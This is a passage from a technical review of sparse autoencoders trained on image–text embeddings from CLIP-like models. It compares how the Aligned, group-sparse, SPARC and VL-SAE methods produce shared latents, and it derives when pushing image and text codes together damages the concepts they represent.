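However, the Aligned SAE's matching accuracy of 0.52 is only partial recovery, far below the 0.81 it achieved in the other test. An SAE that used all its latents for separate image and text copies of half the concepts would score 0.71 on each of those concepts and about 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.35. The ordinary SAE's 0.29 is close to this, and the Aligned SAE is clearly better. The Aligned SAE's directions were about equally accurate in both tests, so the problem is probably that its latents are active on the wrong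 inputs.

The synthetic data are also easier than real data because every caption covers everything in its image. The two tests leave out intermediate cases, such as a pair of directions that are similar but not nearly identical. *Same Concept, Different Directions* retested the penalty and disputes the claim that it is harmless when the directions differ.

### Results on six models

For the main experiment, Dhimoïla and colleagues trained both versions on embeddings of a million image–caption pairs from LAION, a large dataset collected from the web. The embeddings came from two sizes of CLIP, two sizes of OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP), SigLIP and SigLIP2. The table gives the explained variance, the functional alignment $\rho$ (how far links through bimodal latents outweigh links between unimodal ones) and the recall lost by removing all unimodal latents. Each cell shows the value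 without the penalty, then with it.

| Model | $R^2$ | $\rho$ | Increase in $\rho$ | Recall lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.859 → 0.837 | 0.33 → 4.23 | 12.9 times | 0.224 → 0.125 |
| CLIP-L | 0.793 → 0.787 | 1.57 → 4.09 | 2.6 times | 0.039 → 0.021 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.754 → 0.742 | 4.07 → 16.02 | 3.9 times | 0.037 → 0.018 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 0.755 → 0.747 | 8.74 → 16.58 | 1.9 times | 0.001 → 0.000 |
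| SigLIP | 0.788 → 0.784 | 1.37 → 2.18 | 1.6 times | 0.023 → 0.006 |
| SigLIP2 | 0.884 → 0.885 | 0.71 → 1.48 | 2.1 times | 0.007 → −0.006 |

The penalty improved $\rho$, $p_{\text{acc}}$ and FDA and reduced the loss of recall on all six models. Reconstruction got slightly worse on every model except SigLIP2. The smaller CLIP was the only model on which $\rho$ rose by more than an order of magnitude, although the paper reports an increase of that size across models. On the other five, it rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9.

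Without the penalty, four of the six SAEs already had a $\rho$ above 1, meaning that bimodal latents accounted for most of their measured alignment. Removing the unimodal latents from the unpenalised SAEs lowered recall by less than 0.04 on every model except the smaller CLIP. The penalty therefore strengthened a pattern that was already largely present with matching pursuit alone. It had the largest effect on the smaller CLIP, but even with the penalty, removing the unimodal latents lowered that SAE's recall by 0.125, so the conclusion that bimodal latents carry the entire alignment fits this model worst.

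There is also a reason to expect $\rho$ to rise whether or not the concepts improve. The Bridge Score of a latent with itself is its co-activation on pairs, because any direction has a similarity of 1 with itself:

$$\sum_k B_{kk} = \sum_k \mathbb{E}\big[z_k(x)\,z_k(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[z(x)\cdot z(y)\big].$$

Apart from the rescaling of the codes, the penalty rewards this quantity. Nearly all of it comes from bimodal latents, so it goes into the numerator of $\rho$. To some extent, then, a higher $\rho$ only shows that the SAE has optimized its training loss.

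The score $p_{\text{acc}}$ measures whether unimodal directions separate images from text and bimodal directions don't. Dhimoïla and colleagues consider a similar objection here, that the penalty might improve the score simply by giving a bimodal latent similar activations on images and captions. They reply that it can do so only on pairs where the latent is active, which are a tiny fraction of the data. They also found that the directions of many unimodal latents pointed towards the opposite modality in the unpenalised SAE, but almost none did with the penalty. Since the penalty doesn't directly reward fixing unimodal latents, this is better evidence of a real improvement than the rise in $\rho$.

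### Comparison with other types of SAE

The thirteenfold increase on CLIP is also partly due to a weak baseline. Of the five types of SAE that Dhimoïla and colleagues tested without the penalty, matching pursuit had the lowest $\rho$, at 0.33. TopK had the highest, about half that of the Aligned SAE, and it did better than the Aligned SAE on FDA and recall lost.

On CLIP, the Aligned SAE's lead in $\rho$ disappears when the dictionary grows from 8 to 64 times as many latents as dimensions and the number of active latents rises from 20 to 50.

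| Measure | TopK | BatchTopK | Matching pursuit | Aligned SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| $\rho$ | 1.77 | 2.71 | 1.13 | 2.69 |
| FDA | 5.12 | 17.3 | 2.79 | 2.57 |
| $p_{\text{acc}}$ | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Recall lost | 0.024 | 0.089 | 0.13 | 0.052 |
| Distance between seeds | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.32 |

Without any penalty, BatchTopK matches the Aligned SAE on $\rho$ and has almost seven times its FDA. TopK loses less than half as much recall as the Aligned SAE. The Aligned SAE has the best $p_{\text{acc}}$ and reconstructs the embeddings much better than BatchTopK or TopK. Compared with its own baseline, it improves on three of the four modality measures but is slightly worse on FDA.

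These comparisons mix two changes, the penalty and the use of matching pursuit. Training a TopK SAE with the same penalty would help separate their effects. The penalty might work better with TopK, or it might have less to improve.

The last row of the table shows that the equal-energy penalty increased the distance between seeds from 0.26 to 0.32, and it also increased the distance with the smaller dictionary. This is evidence against one of the reasons Dhimoïla and colleagues give for the penalty, which is that it guides training towards "more stable and plausible solutions". The rotation argument in the last section may explain why the penalty doesn't help, but not why it makes stability worse.

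### What the latents represent

Most latents in the Aligned SAE are bimodal and have moderate energy, but a few unimodal latents have very high energy. These are near-copies of one another. Their text-side directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and no two are ever active on the same input. Together they are active on about 46 per cent of all inputs, or 92 per cent of captions if captions make up half the data. In effect, almost every caption activates one version of a single *text* latent, like the one in the toy dictionary {*dog*, *image*, *text*}. Dhimoïla and colleagues found the same pattern in all their matching-pursuit SAEs, with or without the penalty.

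The weaker unimodal latents are harder to interpret. Dhimoïla and colleagues describe them as signals specific to one modality, and some clearly are, such as a latent for badly cropped images and one for captions that list names. But their image-only examples also include electronic devices, sports and famous figures, and their text-only examples include news and traditional holidays. Captions can easily mention sports and photographs can show holiday celebrations, so the dictionary may still have separate image and text latents for these concepts, or the image-only latent may respond to a style of picture that captions rarely describe. One text-only latent, for ink cartridges and birthdays, is also weakly active on similar images, which suggests that the latents don't always separate completely by modality.

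These results are part of a disagreement with Papadimitriou and colleagues, who concluded that single-modality latents link the two modalities by being active together on matching pairs. Dhimoïla and colleagues argue that shared latents provide the link. Both may be right about their own dictionaries. Papadimitriou and colleagues used BatchTopK without a penalty, and Dhimoïla and colleagues acknowledge that some unimodal latents in their own unpenalised SAEs carry cross-modal information. The same embeddings can support a split dictionary or a shared one, so neither result settles how CLIP itself organises its concepts. The Aligned SAE does establish that a mostly shared description is possible with a modest loss of accuracy.

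### Removing the modality gap

If unimodal latents hold only modality-specific information, deleting them should bring images and text together without affecting retrieval. Dhimoïla and colleagues set the activations of all unimodal latents to zero and rebuilt the embeddings from the remaining latents. On CLIP, this reduced the distance between the average image and caption embeddings from 0.72 to 0.04.

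They compared this with two simpler methods: centring, and the shift method of Liang and colleagues, which centres each modality and then adds the midpoint of the two averages to both. For a fair comparison, they applied all three methods to the SAE's reconstructions and took the averages from LAION, even when testing on other datasets. The table shows the change in performance, averaged over the six models.

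| Method | LAION recall | COCO recall | ImageNet zero-shot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unimodal latents | −0.026 | −0.052 | +0.007 |
| Centring | +0.010 | +0.004 | +0.020 |
| Shift | −0.084 | −0.111 | −0.025 |

Removing unimodal latents does much less damage than the shift method, but centring performs better than either on all three tasks. The abstract's claim that the gap closes "without harming performance" is nearly true for the larger models. OpenCLIP-L, for example, keeps its LAION recall of 0.964. But for the smaller CLIP, recall falls from 0.882 to 0.760 on LAION and from 0.534 to 0.430 on COCO. Centring brings a small gain on COCO, whereas *TowerBridge* found that it made retrieval worse.

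The argument for removing unimodal latents is that it mixes images and captions more completely than centring does. Dhimoïla and colleagues measured this by computing the distance from each embedding to its tenth-nearest image, then finding the cut-off that best separates images from captions. An accuracy of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. On CLIP, centring reduced a linear classifier to chance, but the distance test still scored 0.99. It scored 0.63 after the unimodal latents were removed. Removal also transfers better than centring to new data. When centring used averages from LAION, the average COCO image and caption were still 0.35 to 0.51 apart, depending on the model, compared with 0.10 to 0.22 after removal.

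So the modality gap is more than a constant offset, and the unimodal latents capture much of the remaining gap. This supports the idea that modality-specific information is spread over several directions and varies with the input.

### When removal preserves rankings

Dhimoïla and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why removing modality information might leave retrieval intact. They write an embedding as $v = \omega + \gamma$, where $\omega$ is the modality-specific part and $\gamma$ is the shared part. For two candidates $y_i$ and $y_j$ of length 1, the difference in their scores is

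$$v \cdot (y_i - y_j) = \underbrace{\gamma \cdot (y_i - y_j)}_{\text{shared content}} + \underbrace{\omega \cdot (y_i - y_j)}_{\text{modality}}.$$

If $\omega$ has the same dot product with every candidate, the modality term is zero and removing $\omega$ can't change the ranking. If those dot products vary by at most $\varepsilon$, two candidates keep their order whenever their shared content differs by more than $\varepsilon$. The order reverses only if the modality term has the opposite sign to the content term and is larger in magnitude.

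This works for image–text retrieval if the image-specific part of a photograph's embedding is orthogonal to every caption's embedding. Its dot product with every caption is then 0, however much it varies between photographs. Dhimoïla and colleagues say that image-specific information and the information in captions are almost orthogonal in practice.

But the proof removes the modality part only from the query, while the experiment also removes it from the candidates. This can change the ranking even under perfect orthogonality, because cosine similarity divides by length. Suppose the shared part of an image has dot products of 0.30 and 0.28 with the shared parts of two captions. Both full captions have length 1, so the first ranks higher. If their shared parts have lengths of 0.9 and 0.7, the scores after removal are proportional to $0.30/0.9 = 0.33$ and $0.28/0.7 = 0.40$, so the second ranks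 higher. The guarantee would extend to the experiment if all captions' shared parts had the same length, or if the captions were ranked by dot product without rescaling.

The lower recall on CLIP could come from this effect, from imperfect orthogonality, or from unimodal latents that contain shared concepts. Repeating the test with unscaled dot products could isolate the first cause.

### Editing an image with words

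The last application is vector arithmetic. In the paper's example, adding the embedding of the phrase "is not red but blue" to the embedding of a picture of a ruby should give a vector whose nearest image is a sapphire. But the phrase's embedding also includes a large text offset, so the sum lies somewhere between the images and the text. Dhimoïla and colleagues avoid this by adding only the phrase's bimodal latents.

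The test used FashionIQ, a dataset in which each item has a picture of a garment, a description of how another garment differs from it, and a picture of that second garment. The restricted query was slightly better at finding the target on all six models. The average of recall at 10 and recall at 50 rose by between 0.002 (from 0.681 to 0.683 on CLIP) and 0.018 (from 0.794 to 0.812 on SigLIP). On CLIP, the source image alone scored 0.567 and the description alone 0.499, so most of the improvement over either input alone came from combining them rather than from restricting the query.

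The restriction had a larger effect on where the queries lie. Using the same nearest-neighbour test, Dhimoïla and colleagues could tell ordinary queries from real images with an accuracy of 0.86 to 0.99. With restricted queries, the accuracy fell to between 0.61 and 0.77. (The figure for CLIP is 0.77 in the main text and 0.63 in the appendix.) The restricted queries are therefore much closer to real images, but they are not in-distribution, as the paper claims, because that would require an accuracy of 0.5. It would also be useful to know how much of the improvement could come from just subtracting the average caption from the phrase.

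### Limits that the paper acknowledges

Dhimoïla and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty is sensitive to $\beta$ and that they chose its value by trial, without a principled rule. They also acknowledge that they tested only dual encoders, so the same structure may not exist in models that generate text or let image and text interact inside the network.

They also ran their analysis on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original embeddings. On CLIP, reconstruction alone lowers COCO recall from 0.71 to 0.53 and ImageNet zero-shot accuracy from 0.60 to 0.35, even with no latents removed. The information the SAE fails to reconstruct clearly matters for matching images and text, and we can't tell from the experiments whether it would also divide neatly into shared and modality-specific parts.

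## How do methods that force a shared set of active latents work?

The equal-energy penalty compares whole codes, so it favors codes in which an image and its caption use the same latents in the same proportions. Other methods encourage or force the pair to use the same latents but let the strengths differ. This constraint is weaker and probably more realistic, since a caption that mentions a red car in passing may activate *red* much less strongly than the photograph does. Kaushik and colleagues encourage sharing with a penalty. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) makes sharing a hard rule, and *VL-SAE* (Shen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) changes the architecture to make the SAE less likely to split a concept into separate image and text latents.

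### A penalty that makes sharing cheaper

For an image with code $z$ and its caption with code $w$, Kaushik and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \|y-\hat{y}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}.$$

The last term is the group-sparse penalty. Suppose *red* has strength 1 in both the image and the caption. The penalty is $1 + 1 = 2$ if the image uses latent 12 and the caption uses latent 88, but only $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41$ if both use latent 12.

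A shared latent lowers the penalty even when the two strengths differ. If *red* has a strength of 1 in the image and only 0.2 in the caption, the penalty is 1.2 with separate latents and 1.02 with a shared one, because a weak caption activation adds little once the image has activated the same latent. The penalty is still somewhat lower when the strengths are equal. For a shared latent whose two activations add up to 2, it is 1.41 if they are equal and 1.81 if they are 1.8 and 0.2.

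This penalty can also help separate concepts, which the inner product of two codes can't do. In the earlier example, rotating *red* and *car* into two mixtures raises the group-sparse penalty from 1.38 to 1.81, so it favours the original concepts. But because the penalty favours using few latents, it can also favour combining concepts into one latent. If an image and its caption both contain 0.8 of *red* and 0.6 of *car*, the penalty is 1.98 with two shared latents and 1.41 with a single *red car* latent at strength 1.

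All this assumes that the decoder columns have a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could halve every activation and double every column, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

### Why the separate offsets matter

The encoder and decoder weights are the same for both modalities, but the model subtracts one learned offset from images and another from captions, then adds them back after decoding. In the toy case of a dog photograph and a dog caption, the penalty favours sharing only with these offsets. Without them, and with columns of length 1, the penalty is 2.83 for the split dictionary {*dog + image*, *dog + text*} and 3.41 for the shared dictionary {*dog*, *image*, *text*}. The second is higher because the *image* and *text* latents are each active for only one item in the pair, so each adds 1.

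Once the two offsets absorb the *image* and *text* vectors, one shared *dog* latent has a penalty of 1.41, compared with 2 for two separate latents. Each shared concept lowers the penalty by about 0.59, so a scene with several concepts needs the offsets less. With three concepts, the shared dictionary has a slightly lower penalty even without the offsets.

The offsets' separate contribution is unknown, because none of the versions that Kaushik and colleagues compare combines two offsets with no penalty.

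### The shared random mask

During training, the full method also removes each latent with probability $p$ before applying TopK. It removes the same latents for an image and its caption.

Suppose latent 12 represents *red* in images and latent 88 represents it in captions. With $p = 0.2$, latent 12 is masked while latent 88 is available for 16 per cent of pairs. On those pairs, another latent must represent *red* in the image, and latent 88 is a natural replacement if its direction is similar. Latent 88 is then trained on images too, and the penalty is lower because the image and caption share an active latent. Independent masks would work against this, because a latent that the pair already shared would be masked for only one member 32 per cent of the time.

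Masking can also activate rarely used latents. But it may encourage duplicate latents, because an SAE with two latents for *red* can still represent the colour when one is masked. An increase in active latents may therefore reflect more duplicates as well as more concepts.

### Results on images, text and music

Kaushik and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP embeddings of CC3M, a dataset of about 3 million captioned images, and on embeddings of captioned music from CLAP, an audio–text counterpart of CLIP. Each SAE had 8,192 latents, 16 times the embedding dimension, with 32 active per input. They tried four penalty weights between 0.01 and 0.2 and chose 0.05, the largest that still left 32 latents active on average. The mask probability was 0.2 for CLIP and 0.1 for CLAP.

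On both, the full method produced the most bimodal latents and the fewest dead ones (those never active on the 10,000 test pairs). It also produced more latents with a high multimodal monosemanticity score. The table gives counts for three other settings, before and after adding the penalty and mask.

| Embeddings | Active on both | Active on one only | Dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, CC3M | 3,206 → 6,972 | 3,824 → 3,441 | 5,258 → 1,875 |
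| AIMv2, CC3M | 2,152 → 3,910 | 463 → 401 | 9,673 → 7,977 |
| CLIP, COCO | 5,364 → 6,909 | 2,770 → 1,238 | 58 → 45 |

The number of unimodal latents barely fell on SigLIP2 and AIMv2. Nearly all the net increase in bimodal latents came from a drop in dead ones, so the method seems to have added shared latents more than it merged separate ones. The number of unimodal latents fell by more than half only on COCO, where the standard SAE had few dead latents.

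The next table compares how accurately the codes alone match images or sounds with text. The last row is a retrieval task, scored by averaging 1 divided by the correct clip's rank.

| Task | Standard SAE | Penalty | Penalty and mask | Original embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.657 | 0.808 | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.418 | 0.526 | 0.554 | 0.687 |
| ImageNet | 0.303 | 0.354 | 0.373 | 0.686 |
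| Music genres (GTZAN) | 0.376 | 0.705 | 0.672 | 0.710 |
| Instruments (NSynth) | 0.265 | 0.303 | 0.354 | 0.339 |
| Music retrieval (FMACaps) | 0.023 | 0.050 | 0.061 | 0.075 |

The full method recovers 71 per cent of the accuracy that the standard SAE loses on CIFAR-10, but only 18 per cent on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has ten broad classes and ImageNet has a thousand, many of them similar, so the shared latents may capture broad categories much better than fine distinctions. The music codes come closer to matching the original embeddings' performance and exceed it on instruments, although the mask made genre classification worse.

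The gains also depend on the embeddings and settings. On SigLIP2, ImageNet accuracy rose only from 0.451 to 0.481, and CIFAR-10 accuracy fell slightly. In a sweep on CLIP with a weaker penalty and mask, the full method beat the standard SAE in all nine configurations. With a dictionary eight times the embedding size, its lead on ImageNet grew from 0.026 with 16 active latents to 0.110 with 64. With the same dictionary size and number of active latents, the standard SAE scored 0.303 in the main experiment and 0.295 in the sweep, so differences of about 0.01 may be noise.

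Kaushik and colleagues suggest that one could also train on unpaired data, using the penalty only where pairs are available. They expect even a small number of pairs to help, but leave this for future work.

### Naming the concepts behind "blonde"

Shared latents should be easier to name, because one can compare their directions with the embeddings of words. To illustrate this, Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect blonde hair from CLIP embeddings of celebrity photographs. They named each latent after the closest match among 15,000 common words and phrases, then took the dot product of its direction with the classifier's weights. A large value means the latent pushes the classifier towards "blonde".

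The leading names included "cactus" and "polar bear" for the standard SAE, and "blond girl", "blonde woman" and "golden retriever" for the full method. The second list is much more useful, and it suggests that the classifier relies partly on gender, a known spurious correlation in this dataset.

The standard SAE may have a latent for blonde hair despite the odd names. An image-only latent can respond to the right photographs while its direction contains an image offset, which would make its nearest word unreliable. Looking at the photographs that activate the "cactus" latent would show whether this is the case. The example does show a practical drawback of a split dictionary, since inspecting images takes far more work than naming latents from a word list.

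A steering example on music tests the link between modalities more directly. The phrase "A peaceful song" initially retrieved music with no violin. Adding 0.5 to the "violin" latent in the phrase's code retrieved a recording with violin in the background, and adding 1.5 retrieved one with violin as the main instrument.

### SPARC makes one selection for every stream

The group-sparse penalty lets an image and a caption use different latents if doing so reduces reconstruction error by more than it increases the penalty. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues instead select one set of latents for all streams, which are embeddings of the same scene from different encoders. Each stream has its own SAE encoder and decoder. The method adds up the streams' scores for each latent and applies TopK once to the totals. Each stream then keeps its own scores for the selected latents, with negative scores set to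 zero.

For example, suppose only one latent can be active. *Grass* scores 0.9 on the image and −0.2 on the caption, while *dog* scores 0.6 and 0.7. Choosing separately would activate *grass* for the image and *dog* for the caption. Added across the pair, the scores are 0.7 for *grass* and 1.3 for *dog*, so both must use *dog*, and the image's code loses *grass*. If two latents can be active, both are selected. The caption's negative score for *grass* becomes zero, so the image can still represent something the caption lacks, but the caption is left with one nonzero latent instead of two.

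A concept that appears in only one stream can therefore still be represented, but it is at a disadvantage. The training loss adds a second disadvantage, because each stream's code has to reconstruct its own embedding and, through the other decoders, the embeddings of all the other streams. If an image shows grass but its caption doesn't mention it, the caption's code can supply grass to the image decoder only to the extent that the rest of the caption makes grass likely. A latent for grass then helps reconstruct the image from its own code but contributes little to reconstruction across streams.

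Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained on 1.7 million scenes from Open Images, a labelled photo collection. The three streams were CLIP's image encoder, CLIP's text encoder and the image model DINOv2. They used 8,192 latents, with 64 active at a time. They compared joint selection with separate selection in each stream, each with and without the cross-reconstruction loss. They also tested the Universal Sparse Autoencoder (USAE), an earlier method for vision models that encodes one randomly chosen stream at each step and reconstructs all of them.

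To measure alignment, they counted the labels of the 50 test images that most activated a latent in each stream. The label overlap between two streams compares their counts for each label, then divides the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones, so 1 means identical label counts. For models trained on COCO, the last column below gives the share of COCO images whose code ranked the correct caption first.

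| Selection | Cross-reconstruction | Latents active in all streams | Label overlap | COCO recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Yes | 84.4% | 0.80 | 0.421 |
| Joint | No | 98.2% | 0.73 | 0.181 |
| Separate | Yes | 43.6% | 0.26 | 0.365 |
| Separate | No | 85.7% | 0.17 | 0.000 |
| USAE | – | 45.3% | 0.22 | – |

With separate selection and no cross-reconstruction, the method amounts to three unrelated SAEs. Retrieval fails completely, and a given latent number, such as latent 12, means something different in each stream. Yet 86 per cent of latent numbers are active in all three streams, so activity in every stream does not show that a latent represents a shared concept. The counts of Kaushik and colleagues are less susceptible to this problem because their images and captions go through the same encoder weights.

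The two parts of the method also rank differently on label overlap and recall. Joint selection alone gives a label overlap of 0.73, compared with 0.26 for cross-reconstruction alone, but cross-reconstruction alone achieves twice the recall on COCO.

This is probably because joint selection raises the overlap partly by construction. A latent can be active in a stream only on scenes where the combined scores selected it, so its top 50 images in every stream come from the same limited pool. A caption's code also depends on its image, which helps select the caption's active latents. If the tests use the same joint selection as training, some of the measured agreement comes from information leaking between streams. Encoding each stream independently would be a fairer test.

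### What the hard rule costs

Joint selection makes each stream's reconstruction of itself worse. When Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained on CLIP's two encoders alone, switching from separate to joint selection lowered the explained variance from 0.74 to 0.66 for images and from 0.88 to 0.79 for text. But the share of variance in image embeddings explained by a caption's code rose from 0.24 to 0.57.

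Individual latents may also become less informative. The researchers tested how well the best single latent could predict each of 432 Open Images labels. On captions, the average prediction loss was 0.490 for the three unrelated SAEs and 0.565 for the full method, compared with 0.693 for guessing. They caution that this test assumes each label corresponds to one latent. However, the full method's latents were purer than USAE's. Among a latent's top ten images in the CLIP image stream, 80 per cent shared the most frequent label, compared with 60 per cent for USAE.

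Some failures seem consistent with a rule that favours content common to all the streams. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used similarities between codes to highlight the part of an image that matches a word. For "grass", "trees" and "rocks", the highlighting stayed mostly on foreground objects such as a dog, whereas CLIP's own similarities shifted more clearly to the background. The method did let text guide highlighting in DINOv2, which has no text encoder. The average overlap with the true object regions was 0.143, compared with 0.157 for CLIP itself.

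### VL-SAE gives one latent two directions

Shen and colleagues use the same encoder for images and text but a separate decoder for each, so a concept's image and text directions can differ. Latent 12 then has two decoder columns, one for rebuilding images and one for rebuilding text.

In the toy case, the latent's two decoder columns can be *dog + image* and *dog + text*. That one active latent then reconstructs both the photograph and the caption exactly, so the shared dictionary is as sparse as the split one and needs half as many latents. The same is true for baseball, whose two directions are 55 degrees apart. Separate decoders therefore remove the main advantage of splitting, without any penalty on the codes.

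The encoder uses distance. It rescales the embedding and each latent's weight vector $w_i$ to length 1 and computes

$$z_i = 2 - \left\|\frac{x}{\|x\|} - \frac{w_i}{\|w_i\|}\right\| = 2 - \sqrt{2 - 2\cos(x, w_i)},$$

then applies TopK. By the triangle inequality, a latent's scores on an image and its caption can't differ by more than the distance between the two embeddings. Shen and colleagues argue that similar images and texts will therefore activate the same latents.

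The bound is loose for CLIP-like models. Liang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.82 between CLIP's average image embedding and its average caption embedding, so matching pairs must be at least that far apart on average. A latent could score 1.3 on a photograph and 0.5 on its caption without violating the bound, and TopK might then keep it only for the photograph. For any given weights, ranking latents by distance gives the same order as ranking them by cosine similarity, so TopK would select the same latents either way. Any benefit of using distance must therefore come from the activation strengths and their effect on training.

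The evidence suggests some benefit. On OpenCLIP, Shen and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between the images and the texts that most activated each latent. It was 0.1890 for a standard SAE, 0.1891 with a cosine encoder, 0.2016 with the distance encoder, and 0.2134 after they added separate decoders. The similarity between different latents' images and texts fell from 0.1688 to 0.1149, so the latents also became more distinct.

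They then added the similarity of the codes, multiplied by a weight chosen for each task, to CLIP's ordinary image–text similarity. This raised average accuracy on 14 classification datasets by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on model size. The gain is weak evidence for the concepts, because a weight of zero gives the original classifier, so a well-chosen weight can hardly make it worse.

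VL-SAE's loss for CLIP-like models is the reconstruction error on images plus the reconstruction error on text. This sum would be the same if every caption were attached to the wrong image, so the SAE learns nothing from co-occurrence and relies entirely on the alignment that CLIP learned from image–text pairs. If a latent's encoder weights are close to both photographs of baseball and captions about softball, its image and text decoder columns can represent these two different concepts without increasing the loss. *SAVERA* (2026) also combines a shared encoder with separate decoders but adds explicit loss terms that align the codes.

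### Different assumptions about directions, pairs and private content

| | Group-sparse SAE | SPARC | VL-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions for one latent | One, plus an offset for each modality | One for each stream | One for each modality |
| Use of pairs in training (CLIP-like models) | Penalty and shared mask | Joint selection and cross-reconstruction | None |
| Content found in one modality | Allowed, at full cost | Competes for places in every stream's code | Allowed, at no extra cost |

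The group-sparse SAE makes the strongest assumption about directions. It suits embeddings in which images and text differ mainly by a constant offset, and *Same Concept, Different Directions* examines what group-sparse penalties do when the difference varies between concepts. SPARC doesn't need directions to be similar, so it can be used with DINOv2 and CLIP, whose embeddings have different numbers of dimensions, but it depends most on complete pairs. VL-SAE needs image and text embeddings to be close enough for the same encoder weights to work on both.

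None of the three methods reserves latents for private content. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (Zhu and Luo, 2026) does, using one shared dictionary and a private dictionary for each model. A learned gate between 0 and 1 divides each latent's activation between the shared and private dictionaries. The paper criticises SPARC and USAE for aligning only the numbering of latents while each model keeps its own directions. Keeping separate directions may be an advantage for images and text, if their directions differ.

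On three vision models, Zhu and Luo's shared dictionary explained 54 per cent of the variance, and their full model explained 60 per cent. In the same tests, SPARC explained 55 per cent when it reconstructed a model's activations from that model's own code and 41 per cent when it used another model's code. USAE explained 61 and 20 per cent respectively. Zhu and Luo compare their 54 per cent with SPARC's 41, but their figure comes from the easier task of reconstructing each model from its own code. They tested only image encoders, so it remains open whether a gate could separate *red* from bad cropping when the other stream is text.

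## When does pushing image and text codes together damage the concepts?

The group-sparse SAE and the Aligned SAE use one decoder column per latent for both images and text. This does no harm when a concept has the same direction in both, but when the directions differ, the shared column can't match either exactly. A penalty that pushes the SAE to share may then make it represent both less accurately. *Same Concept, Different Directions*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop on interpretability, works out when this happens for each penalty. It proposes training separate SAEs and matching their latents afterwards.

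### The cost of one shared column

Suppose a single concept has image direction $\phi$ and text direction $\psi$, both of length 1, with cosine similarity $\rho$ between 0 and 1. The concept has strength 1 in every input, and the SAE activates one latent per input. Each latent's column has length 1, and its activation is the dot product of that column with the input.

The SAE can keep two columns, $\phi$ and $\psi$. Reconstruction is then exact, but the image and text codes have no latent in common. Or it can use one averaged column, $(\phi+\psi)/\|\phi+\psi\|$, for both. The dot product of this column with each direction is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, which leaves a squared error of

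$$1-\frac{1+\rho}{2}=\frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

in each modality, or $1-\rho$ in total.

The equal-energy penalty subtracts $\lambda$ times the inner product of the two codes. With two columns the inner product is 0, and so is the total loss. With the averaged column the loss is $(1-\rho)-\lambda(1+\rho)/2$, which is below 0 when

$$\lambda > \frac{2(1-\rho)}{1+\rho}.$$

The group-sparse penalty charges $2\lambda$ for two columns, because each is active on only one member of the pair. The averaged column costs $(1-\rho)+\lambda\sqrt{1+\rho}$, so it wins when

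$$\lambda > \frac{1-\rho}{2-\sqrt{1+\rho}}.$$

With this penalty, the SAE can also switch the latent off. The penalty is then zero but neither embedding is reconstructed, so the total loss is 2, which is lower than the loss with the averaged column when $\lambda > \sqrt{1+\rho}$. Switching the latent off is never worthwhile under the equal-energy penalty, because that penalty rewards activity.

| Cosine $\rho$ | Equal-energy merges above | Group-sparse merges above | Group-sparse switches off above | Error per modality after merging |
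|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.645 | 1.225 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.161 | 1.378 | 0.05 |

At $\rho = 0.5$, merging loses a quarter of the squared length of each embedding. At $\rho = 0.9$, the image and text directions are only 26 degrees apart, so merging starts at a much lower weight and does much less damage. In both cases, the best dictionary switches from fully split to fully merged at the threshold weight and is never partly merged.

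### What the thresholds imply for the published weights

The group-sparse thresholds in the table assume a concept of strength 1. For a concept of constant strength $z$, each threshold is the table value times $z$. The reconstruction error grows with $z^2$ and the penalty only with $z$, so weak concepts merge first.

Kaushik and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.05 with 32 active latents. If those latents contribute about equally to an embedding of length 1, each has a strength of about 0.18. At that strength, the merging threshold for the baseball directions, whose similarity is 0.58, is 0.10, twice the weight they used. The penalty would therefore leave a typical baseball latent split, merge it if its strength were between about 0.04 and 0.09, and switch it off below that. This rough estimate suggests that the damage falls mainly on faint concepts.

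Strength cancels out of the equal-energy threshold, since a concept's error and its contribution to the inner product both grow with $z^2$. For baseball the threshold is 0.53. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a weight of about 0.0001. Even if their loss averages the error over 512 coordinates, which would make the effective weight about 0.05, the penalty should merge only directions with a cosine above 0.95. (The proposition uses the raw inner product, whereas they rescale the codes to length 1. With one concept this lowers the threshold to $1-\rho$, which changes little.)

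### What the one-concept setting leaves out

The most important omission is a second active latent. At $\rho = 0.5$ we can write the two directions as

$$\phi = 0.87\,u + 0.5\,r, \qquad \psi = 0.87\,u - 0.5\,r,$$

where $u$ is the averaged column and $r$ is a column at right angles to it. An SAE with the columns $u$, $r$ and $-r$ and two active latents reconstructs both embeddings exactly, and the image and caption still share $u$. Under the equal-energy penalty its loss is $-0.75\lambda$. The split dictionary has a loss of 0 and the merged one $0.5-0.75\lambda$, so the shared column with corrections beats both at any positive weight. The trade-off between alignment and reconstruction disappears.

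The group-sparse penalty applies in full to each correction, because each is active in only one modality. The total penalty for the three columns is $\lambda\big(\sqrt{1+\rho}+\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}\big)$, which is less than the split dictionary's $2\lambda$ only if $\rho$ is above 7/9 (about 0.78). At $\rho = 0.5$ the SAE would still either split or merge.

In a real SAE with 32 active latents per input, using an extra latent to correct for baseball leaves one fewer for other details of the scene, so the SAE loses some accuracy elsewhere. The theorem of Kaushik and colleagues makes the same exchange, adding one active latent per embedding to get a shared latent. The propositions in *Same Concept, Different Directions* rule out this exchange by assumption, so they don't contradict the theorem.

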